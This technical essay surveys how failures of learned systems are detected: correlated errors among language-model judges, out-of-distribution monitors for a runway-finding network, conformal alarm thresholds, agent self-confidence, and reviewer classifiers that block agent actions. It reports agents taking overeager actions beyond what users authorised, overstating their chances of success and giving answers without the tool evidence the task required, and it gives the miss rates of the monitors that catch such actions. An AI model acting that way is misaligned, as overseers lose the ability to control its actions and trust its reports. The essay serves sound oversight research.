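For language models, a tenth is optimistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means two judges are both wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so a second judge would catch only about 40% of the first judge's errors.

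Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Mixing leading models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, worked better.

Models' errors also overlap when they answer questions themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models in a redundant system with better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

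Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But as Knight and Leveson pointed out about their programs, it doesn't matter in operation why two versions fail on the same input.

Adding models to a panel does not necessarily make its majority vote reliable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, though weaker models on the panel may also have outvoted stronger ones.

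Program code shows a similar pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models, some of them fairly old, write solutions to 224 problems. Voting among five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Voting among five versions from the same model achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second opinion would be most useful. Some pairs of models overlapped much less than others, so it is worth measuring the overlap on the actual task before choosing a pair.

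### Comparing the model with something else

Agreement between two angle-of-attack sensors is strong evidence that their reading is correct, because both respond to the same air and unrelated defects are unlikely to produce the same wrong angle. The sensors can still share an error, as on the 1991 test flight, but engineers can look for physical causes, such as where the sensors are mounted.

Two language models may agree because the answer is right or because they learned the same mistake from similar training data, so agreement alone doesn't show that the answer is right. Often there is also no quantity to measure, as there is when aircraft sensors measure the outside air. For example, an employee at the refund desk might ask two models whether a customer's complaint is reasonable. Disagreement is harder to interpret too. If two sensors differ by 20 degrees, at least one is wrong, but two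 different replies to a customer can both be acceptable, so reverting after every difference would cause many false alarms.

When a question has one right answer and the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the refund desk could send the case to an employee. It should be much more reluctant to give the AI systems extra authority just because they agree.

A rule-based check, where possible, is usually better evidence. Before the refund desk pays, an ordinary program can look up the order, confirm that the shop has not already refunded it and compare the refund with the price. The maintenance agent's gateway can request a web page from a server before allowing a restart. If the page loads normally, the server probably doesn't need a restart. These checks can contain mistakes, but they don't inherit them from a model's training data.

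But these checks catch only the faults they test for. In both the 1986 experiment and its repetition, 21 programs passed all 200 acceptance tests but failed later. The refund desk's program can confirm that a customer paid $80 for a lamp, but not that the lamp arrived broken.

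## Detecting that a learned system is outside the conditions it was built for

Comparing channels reveals a faulty part, but a learned component can give wrong answers while every part of it works as built. Engineers start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and change those values until its answers to thousands of examples are mostly right, rather than writing its rules themselves. If conditions in service differ from those in the examples, the answers may get worse.

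Detecting that a learned component is outside its intended conditions is easiest to study when the component has a narrow task, because engineers can then define a right answer. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to draw a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They specified the conditions in which the network should work and tested three kinds of monitor on it.

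### Outside the domain, unfamiliar, or wrong

The operational design domain is the written list of conditions under which a system is designed and approved to work. For the runway finder, the list includes clear daylight, painted runway markings, a distance of at most three nautical miles and a bank angle of at most 10 degrees. An ordinary program can check the distance and bank angle from navigation data, without using the image.

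An input is unfamiliar, or *out-of-distribution*, if it differs in kind from the training data. The training data may not match the design domain. Dario and colleagues used a public data set that other researchers had built for finding runways, but only 64% of its 12,212 training images fell within the landing geometry they had listed, and they discarded the rest.

The competence envelope is the range of inputs on which the system performs acceptably. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it more strictly, for a network *f*, as the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = *Ω*(*x*), where *Ω*(*x*) is the right answer. Each network has its own envelope, and retraining changes it. Nobody can determine the boundary in advance, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

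People often treat these as one problem, but each can occur without the others:

| Example | Inside the design domain? | Like the training data? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft banks 11 degrees, one more than the list allows, and the image looks ordinary | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| The runway lies in red desert, which appears in no training image, but its markings are clear | Yes | **No** | Yes |
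| An ordinary approach in clear daylight, with the box in the wrong place | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Learned systems are often right outside the conditions they were built for and sometimes wrong within them. In Dario and colleagues' test, about a fifth of the images lay outside the approved landing geometry, and the runway finder was right on 78% of those. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that sorted photographs into ten classes, then brightened the photographs in steps. The network got 6% of the originals wrong, even though they came from the same collection as its training data. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at the first step, 55% at the second and 38% at the third. No particular brightness separates familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones.

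Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they could do because they knew which images they had added to each test. When the added images showed new kinds of object, every answer the network gave about them was wrong by definition, which favoured the detector. In at least half of these tests, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the added images were blurred, brightened or deliberately misleading versions of familiar ones.

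### How the main detectors score an input

Most detectors turn each input into a number and raise an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold.

**Distance in feature space.** Just before its final answer, a network reduces an image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers calculate the average features *μ*(*c*) of the training images in each class *c*, and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new image with features *e* gets the score

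*d* = the smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*e* − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*(*c*)).

With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, an image with a feature value of 16 has a squared distance of ((16 − 10)/2)² = 9.

Training gives a network no reason to develop features that it doesn't need. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The distance score was higher for a random dog than for a random familiar image 53.7% of the time (an AUROC of 0.537), compared with 50% for guessing. On larger networks, they improved detection by over ten percentage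 points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But choosing those combinations required examples of the unfamiliar images, and combinations that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image did worse on others.

Another common score is the network's confidence in its answer. Li and colleagues object that this confidence is only about which of the known labels fits best. A network trained only on cats and dogs may be very confident that an aeroplane is a dog.

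**Ensemble disagreement.** Engineers train several networks for the same job and measure the spread of their answers. For *N* networks with answers *f*₁ to *f*_N and mean answer *m*, the score is

*u* = [(*f*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*f*_N − *m*)²] / *N*.

Suppose that five networks estimate the horizontal position of a runway corner. Answers of 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101 pixels have a variance of 0.4, while 80, 95, 95, 110 and 120 have a variance of 190. The variance can also be low when the answers are wrong, because all five networks can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs.

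**Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on the same images as the working network. If *E* compresses and *D* rebuilds, the score is

*r* = ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. The idea is that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. However, a uniformly grey image of thick fog may be easy to rebuild although the training set contained no fog. The score also measures only familiarity, so it gives no warning of an ordinary image that the working network gets wrong.

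### A threshold with a known false-alarm rate

None of these formulas determines how high a score should be before it causes an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data that the engineers have kept out of training. They run the detector on *n* inputs from normal operation, sort the scores, and choose a false-alarm rate *α*. The threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

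With 999 calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of 1%, *k* = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. The system raises an alarm when a new score exceeds the 990th smallest calibration score.

If the new input comes from the same conditions as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. This is true however the scores are distributed and however poor the detector is. A detector that gave every image a random score would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it would detect only 1% of real problems.

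At a false alarm rate of 1%, a vision system that makes ten decisions a second would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. If each alarm caused a latched reversion, the system would rarely stay in its full mode for a minute.

Lowering the rate takes more data. With 999 calibration scores, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is one in a thousand, which still means 36 false alarms an hour. Guaranteeing one an hour would require at least 35,999 scores. They would have to come from many flights, because a thousand consecutive frames from one landing show the same weather, light and runway. Even then, the guaranteed rate is an average over flights. A 1% rate could mean one false alarm in every hundred frames of every flight, or a continuous false alarm throughout one flight in a hundred.

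Robotics researchers often calibrate alarm thresholds on whole runs for a similar reason. If a robot's task takes 300 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 95% of successful runs would include at least one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore takes the highest score in each calibration run and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those maximums. About one in ten normal runs then causes an alarm, however many steps it has. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also varies the threshold during the run, because scores are often lowest at the start. Its method raises an alarm only if the robot's observations and planned actions both look abnormal. This produces no more false alarms than either score would alone, but it misses failures that only one score reveals.

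### Waiting for the alarm to persist

A persistence filter can also reduce false alarms by ignoring an alarm until it has lasted for several decisions. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 28 hours. Waiting for the third alarm adds only 0.2 seconds, during which an airliner on approach travels about 14 metres.

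But false alarms on video are not independent, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 alarms then form about 36 episodes an hour, averaging ten frames each. A filter that requires three alarms in a row removes only the shortest episodes and leaves about 29. To get down to one an hour, the filter would have to require 35 in a row, which takes 3.4 seconds, or about 240 metres of travel.

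The filter can also delay real alarms for much longer than its nominal wait. If the detector flags 80% of frames during a real failure, with gaps at random, it would take about 20 minutes on average to get 35 flags in a row. Airbus's one-second test had the same flaw on Qantas flight 72. A rule such as 25 flags in the last 35 frames allows gaps but lets more false alarms through.

### When new data stop resembling the calibration data

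The conformal guarantee holds only if new inputs are *exchangeable* with the calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally probable. A changed camera, a new season or an unusual airport can violate this assumption by making new inputs differ from the calibration inputs, and so can the dangerous conditions the detector is meant to catch.

The false-alarm rate can then rise far above the chosen value. One of Dario and colleagues' monitors measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with the training set. When the researchers added the mildest of three levels of random noise, the monitor rejected almost every image, although the runway finder was still right on 68% of them.

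The monitor can also miss most errors, since its guarantee covers only false alarms. With medium frosted-glass blur, the runway finder was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor missed about 85% of those errors. Blurred images can have ordinary brightness and colour.

Roboticists now test whether failure alarms work in unfamiliar conditions. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates its alarm on successful runs of tasks from the robot's training, then tests it on tasks the robot has not seen. It also records when a robot strays and later recovers, so an alarm during the lapse counts as correct even if the robot finishes the job. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training and calibrating the detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more robust. This may help with the changes engineers anticipate, but the guarantee from calibration still doesn't cover others.

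### Results from runway vision

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which they had used in training. They counted an image as an error unless the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By that strict standard, the runway finder was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

The design-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. It could not check the weather, because the data set did not record it. The image-property monitor measured brightness and edges. The internal-feature monitor recorded the ranges of the network's internal values on training images that the network had handled correctly, and rejected any image that produced values outside those ranges. The percentages in the table are calculated from the paper's published rates.

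| Monitor | Share of wrong outputs rejected | Share of right outputs rejected | Error rate among outputs that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together reject about half of the errors, but they also reject correct outputs. A monitor that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of right and wrong outputs, and the design-domain and image-property monitors did barely better than that. Only the internal-feature monitor clearly distinguished errors from correct outputs. Dario and colleagues infer that the monitors complement one another because the gains from the separate monitors nearly add up. But random monitors would also have nearly additive gains, because they would mostly reject different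 images.

At the highest noise level, the runway finder was wrong on 82% of images, and the internal-feature monitor rejected only about 6% of those errors. This monitor checks features inside the runway finder's own network, so the same noise can distort both the network's output and the features being checked. The image-property monitor rejected every image at that noise level. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend running the simpler monitors first, although they conclude that all three raise too many false alarms for safety-critical use.

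Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, used internal features more selectively. Their network locates the four corners of a runway, and an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. They separated the network's features into 512 recurring patterns and looked for those that appeared at similar rates in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. Such patterns probably reflect runway edges and markings rather than the style of the images. A simple monitor checks whether enough of these patterns are present. It could catch cases where the network has failed to find the runway even though the image is inside the design domain and causes no disagreement in an ensemble.

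With about 34 of the patterns, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96, but it only had to distinguish image crops that contained the runway from crops that left out all four corners. That is much easier than detecting that a visible corner is three pixels from where the network put it. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not give the detection rate at a given false-alarm rate.

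### Can any detector recognise the unfamiliar?

Better engineering may improve these results, but mathematicians have found limits that it cannot remove. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines algorithms that learn only from familiar examples and must then detect unfamiliar ones of any kind. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm guarantees that its error will approach the lowest achievable value as the number of examples grows. Even when they cannot overlap, a standard type of network can provide this guarantee only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

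*GradPCA* (2025) includes a simpler result. For any detector and any fixed set of familiar conditions, there are unfamiliar conditions in which the detector does no better than guessing. A useful detector has to accept some inputs as familiar, and unfamiliar conditions could produce only inputs that it accepts. The detector would then miss all of them, so in a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it would be right at most half the time.

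That argument depends on the worst possible conditions, which may never occur. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable under assumptions that are often plausible. They strengthen one negative result by proving that even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, this is not enough to guarantee a weaker kind of learning, in which nobody can say beforehand how many examples the algorithm will need. But suppose that every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within *τ* of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples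 are enough.

Covering all possible inputs may take an impossibly large number of examples. If an input has 100 features and each needs only ten examples to cover its range, covering every combination would take 10¹⁰⁰ examples. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, which is probably one reason detectors do better in practice than the worst case suggests.

A gap may also not exist in the cases that matter for reversion. Many benchmarks use contrasts as stark as a photograph of a dinosaur and one of a truck. But fog thickens gradually, with no gap between an approach that the runway finder can handle and one it cannot. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that current methods may succeed partly because the benchmarks have convenient properties.

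Detectors can also learn from unlabelled data collected while the system is in use. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the detector's error approaches the best possible value given enough labelled familiar data and enough unlabelled data. This seems a good way to adapt to fog at a particular airport over a winter, but it does not help on the first foggy morning because the system has not yet collected any images of fog.

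### What each monitor should be allowed to trigger

A design-domain check can justify a reversion by itself. Once an aircraft leaves the domain, the tests behind the system's approval no longer apply, even if the runway finder is still correct. Engineers can also estimate what share of out-of-scope use such a check will catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle component intended for use in Germany. If half of all use outside its intended scope happens abroad, and a location check catches 99% of that half, the check catches 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of all such use. Engineers can measure a statistical detector's false alarms, but they cannot make the same calculation for it because they have no representative sample of the conditions that nobody anticipated.

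Statistical detectors are better suited to discarding single outputs than to triggering reversion. If a system produces ten outputs a second, discarding 1% of them does little harm, but reverting each time would mean 360 reversions an hour and make the system unusable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful answer as fact. The runway finder could do this for a few frames while the aircraft relied on the last good position. The system would revert if that position stopped being accurate before a usable output arrived.

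Engineers can sometimes measure danger directly instead of detecting whether conditions are unfamiliar. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a rover built with a monitor that hands control to a simpler controller when the rover breaks set safety limits, which can include limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The paper leaves detectors of unfamiliar inputs to future work. A distance limit works whether glare, fog or poor training data caused the network's mistake, but it requires a distance measurement that doesn't depend on the network and a danger that engineers can express as a number.

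## Detecting that an agent is failing at an open-ended task

A distance limit can protect a rover because engineers can measure how far it is from a wall. They often have nothing comparable to measure for an agent with an open-ended task. Suppose the maintenance agent has to find out why the company's website is slow. It reads the logs, concludes that the database server is too small and rents a bigger one. Every command succeeds, and the site speeds up that evening because traffic falls after office hours. The site is slow again on Monday morning because the real cause, a badly written database query, hasn't been fixed.

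An aircraft can detect a faulty angle-of-attack sensor by comparing it with two others, but an agent repairing a slow website has no second instrument to check its diagnosis against. If the diagnosis is wrong, the evidence arrives days after the agent has finished. Until then, the log records a plausible diagnosis, tidy commands and a faster site, just as it would after a correct repair. Samani and Atkeson draw a similar distinction for robots, where a program can check in advance whether a plan obeys the rules of the task, but only carrying out the plan shows whether it succeeds.

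Engineers therefore have to use indirect signs of failure. The agent can estimate its chances of success or ask for help, a second model can judge each action, and an ordinary program can look for repeated errors, loops and overrun budgets.

### The agent's own confidence

An agent's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Confidence also has to *discriminate*, meaning it is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. An agent that predicted 40% every time and succeeded 40% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions wouldn't help anyone decide which tasks to take away from it.

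Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident throughout, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Estimates made before the work, when the agent had less information, tended to distinguish successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant.

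A reversion needs a warning while the agent is still working. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence can provide one. Five open-weight models worked on research questions that took up to 80 searches and page visits, and stated their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence separated successful attempts from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. The figure was at most 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. Measures based on the probabilities the models gave to their own words did worse, and combining five measures was no better than stated confidence alone.

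Li and colleagues attribute the weak signal from an agent's early confidence partly to changes of direction. In one task, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different clues, then rose to 85% when it opened the right man's Wikipedia page. If the task had passed to a person when confidence fell below 60%, the agent would have stopped one step before finding him. On the hardest web-search questions, 87% of attempts included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Confidence before the last change had almost no correlation with the outcome.

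In the same study, restarting the task when final confidence was low also worked better than intervening midway. Restarting suits research, where a failed attempt wastes computing time but changes nothing, but the maintenance agent may already have altered ten servers by the time it reports low confidence at the end of a task. One way to use this late signal is to let the agent finish its work on a copy of the system and apply the changes to the real one only if its final confidence is high.

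Researchers are also trying to get better predictions of success from the same agents. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicted success from the internal values of three small open models working on command-line, database and Python tasks. These values were better predictors than the models' text or word probabilities. The method needs no extra questions or repeated attempts, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models don't have. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) instead collected confidence signals from the agent's whole run and trained a simple model to turn them into a probability of success. This method beat strong alternatives on eight benchmarks, but because it uses complete runs, it is better suited to judging finished work than to interrupting an agent partway through.

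Training can also reward an agent for accurate predictions. One existing method uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds 22% of the time and always predicts 77% has an average penalty of

0.22 × (1 − 0.77)² + 0.78 × 0.77² ≈ 0.47.

If the agent always predicted 22%, its penalty would fall to 0.17. The penalty could fall further only if the agent learned which tasks it was likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind trained models to judge single answers, not whether a long task would eventually succeed.

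### Knowing when to ask

An agent can also stop and ask for help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude can recognize some of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

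Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) or get approval (11%). None of these common reasons is that the agent's approach isn't working. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of interruptions the reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users thus seem to catch problems that the agent does not report, although Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups.

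Counting questions says little about whether they are the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding and database agents tasks with missing or ambiguous information. It measures precision *P*, the share of questions that address a real obstacle, and recall *R*, the share of obstacles that the agent asks about, and combines them as

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a task has five obstacles and the agent asks 20 questions that cover all five, its recall is 100% but its precision is 25%, so *F* is 40%. An agent therefore can't get a high score by asking about everything.

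No frontier model tested recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and never noticed that information was missing. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made the error anyway, and still others asked questions too broad to resolve the problem. After training, a model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

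*CLEAT* (2026) also measures how often an agent asks for clarification separately from how accurately it judges whether to ask. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in this accuracy.

Benchmarks can make asking the user for clarification look more useful than it is. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts a request for needed information or permission as a clarification even if nobody answers it. To estimate what asking could achieve, it replaces the result of any run that contains a question with the average result of three runs with full instructions. This assumes that one question would have given the agent everything it was missing, but a real user may answer only the question asked or be unavailable.

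An answer to an agent's question may come too late to be useful if the agent has already built half a program. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that earlier agent benchmarks did not vary when the clarification arrived. It also cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. If that applies to a real deployment, a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many questions, and somebody has to be available to answer them.

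Even an agent that asked perfect questions could fail silently. The request to find out why the website is slow is clear enough, and the maintenance agent has all the access it needs. It has nothing to ask because it mistakenly believes it has found the cause.

### A second model that judges each action

A second model can judge an agent's actions without relying on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that leans towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about the same information before making a final decision.

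Anthropic first published error rates for this system when auto mode launched. In a test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. They missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

The 17% is the most relevant of these figures, but it is based on only 52 cases. With about nine misses, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may do worse on those.

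In newer results that Anthropic had by August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, who caught only 13.6%. On a set of artificial attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex has similar error rates. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that in a sample of user-approved requests to act outside the sandbox, the reviewer refused 9 in 1,000. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since users also approve things they shouldn't. On artificial cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer missed 9.7%. Most of Codex's actions stay inside the sandbox and never reach the reviewer,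 so its refusals are only 0.07% of all actions. A low rate per action may therefore reflect how few actions the reviewer sees. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also has a reviewer model. According to Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Both figures include correct blocks, so they are not error rates. During testing, Cursor ran the same case several times to look for inconsistent verdicts, such as six approvals and four blocks. The cause was usually an unclear policy or prompt. If a single verdict decided whether to revert in such a case, the outcome would depend partly on chance.

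All three reviewers look for dangerous actions, which is different from detecting failure. When the maintenance agent rents a bigger database server within its budget, a reviewer has no reason to block the action because it is authorised and reversible. Auto mode won't catch a bug fix that doesn't work, since most edits to project files skip the classifier. A second model could also judge the quality of the work, but it might make the same mistake as the agent, since leading models share many errors.

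### Why most blocks can be false alarms

A reviewer that wrongly blocks only 0.4% of benign actions can still be wrong most of the time when it blocks something, because dangerous actions are rare. Nobody has published how rare they are, but if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 benign ones. The table applies Anthropic's first published rates to these 100,000 actions.

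| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Blocks 8.5% of benign actions, misses 6.6% of dangerous ones | Blocks 0.4%, misses 17% |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Benign actions blocked | About 8,500 | About 400 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.1% | 17% |

With both stages, about five blocks in six are false alarms. In general, if a fraction *q* of actions is dangerous, the reviewer catches a fraction *r* of them and it blocks a fraction *f* of benign actions, the share of correct blocks is

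*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

If one action in 100 were dangerous, about 68% of the reviewer's blocks would be correct. If only one in 10,000 were dangerous, 2% would be correct. The same reviewer could therefore seem excellent at one company and useless at another, depending on how often each company's agents attempt something dangerous.

When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, halving the reviewer's false alarms increases the share of its blocks that are correct more than catching every dangerous action would. If the reviewer blocked 0.2% of benign actions instead of 0.4%, 29% of its blocks would be correct. If it caught all 100 dangerous actions but still blocked 0.4% of benign ones, 20% would be correct. But 17 of the 100 dangerous actions would still go ahead in the first case and none in the second, so the share of correct blocks is a poor measure of safety by itself.

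The high share of false alarms is a good reason for Claude Code and Codex not to revert after a single block. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

### Repeated errors, loops and overrun budgets

An ordinary program can track how often a tool has failed, how many times the agent has repeated the same call, and how much time and money it has spent. These measurements don't depend on any model's judgement, but it is unclear how many failures they would reveal.

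Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, tested what happens when agents' tools fail. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The researchers connected the agents to their tools through a program that could return an error or delay, withhold or change a reply. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 public software projects. About 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent, meaning they lasted until somebody repaired the tool.

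The experiment covered 25 tasks on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with three different agent frameworks. The average score for task completion was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them. The agents still finished 93% of the runs with faults, compared with 98% of those without, so checking only whether an agent had finished would have missed most of the decline.

The agents treated permanent failures as temporary. After a tool failed, they typically guessed that the format was wrong, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it continued until it reached its turn limit. In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, all of it from the larger model, the agent never correctly distinguished a permanent fault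 from a temporary one.

A program that counts errors could make this distinction. Suppose that only 10% of tool errors are lasting, and that a passing error has an 80% chance of clearing before the next attempt. After *n* failures in a row, the probability that the fault is lasting is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ⁻¹).

This gives a 10% probability of a lasting error after one failure, 36% after two, 74% after three and 93% after four. So even if most errors are temporary, four identical failures are strong evidence of a lasting error. The attempts need some time between them, because a temporary error may outlast four tries in the same second.

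A loop detector would still miss most of the runs affected by faults in this experiment. Faults affected 395 runs, but an agent called the same failing tool three or more times in a row in only 38 of them. After a failed call, agents tried a different tool 57% of the time and stopped using tools and gave an answer 22% of the time. A detector that counted changes of approach would catch more of these cases, but it would also interrupt normal work, since nearly nine in ten attempts at Li and colleagues' hardest search questions included a change of direction.

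Counting errors misses some faults. In 19% of the fault mix, the tool returned a wrong or malformed answer without reporting an error. When a tool kept returning wrong values in the right format, the agents made more calls to it on average than when it reported errors, and those calls looked like progress.

The agents also sometimes gave a plausible answer without evidence from the tools. In one run, the agent was meant to use a unit converter but calculated every conversion from memory, and it scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 such runs among the 450 in the fault condition and 21 among the 450 comparable runs without faults, so the faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27, the agent had called no tool. A simple check would catch those runs. If a task requires current data and the agent has not called the tool that supplies it, a person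 should review the answer before anyone uses it.

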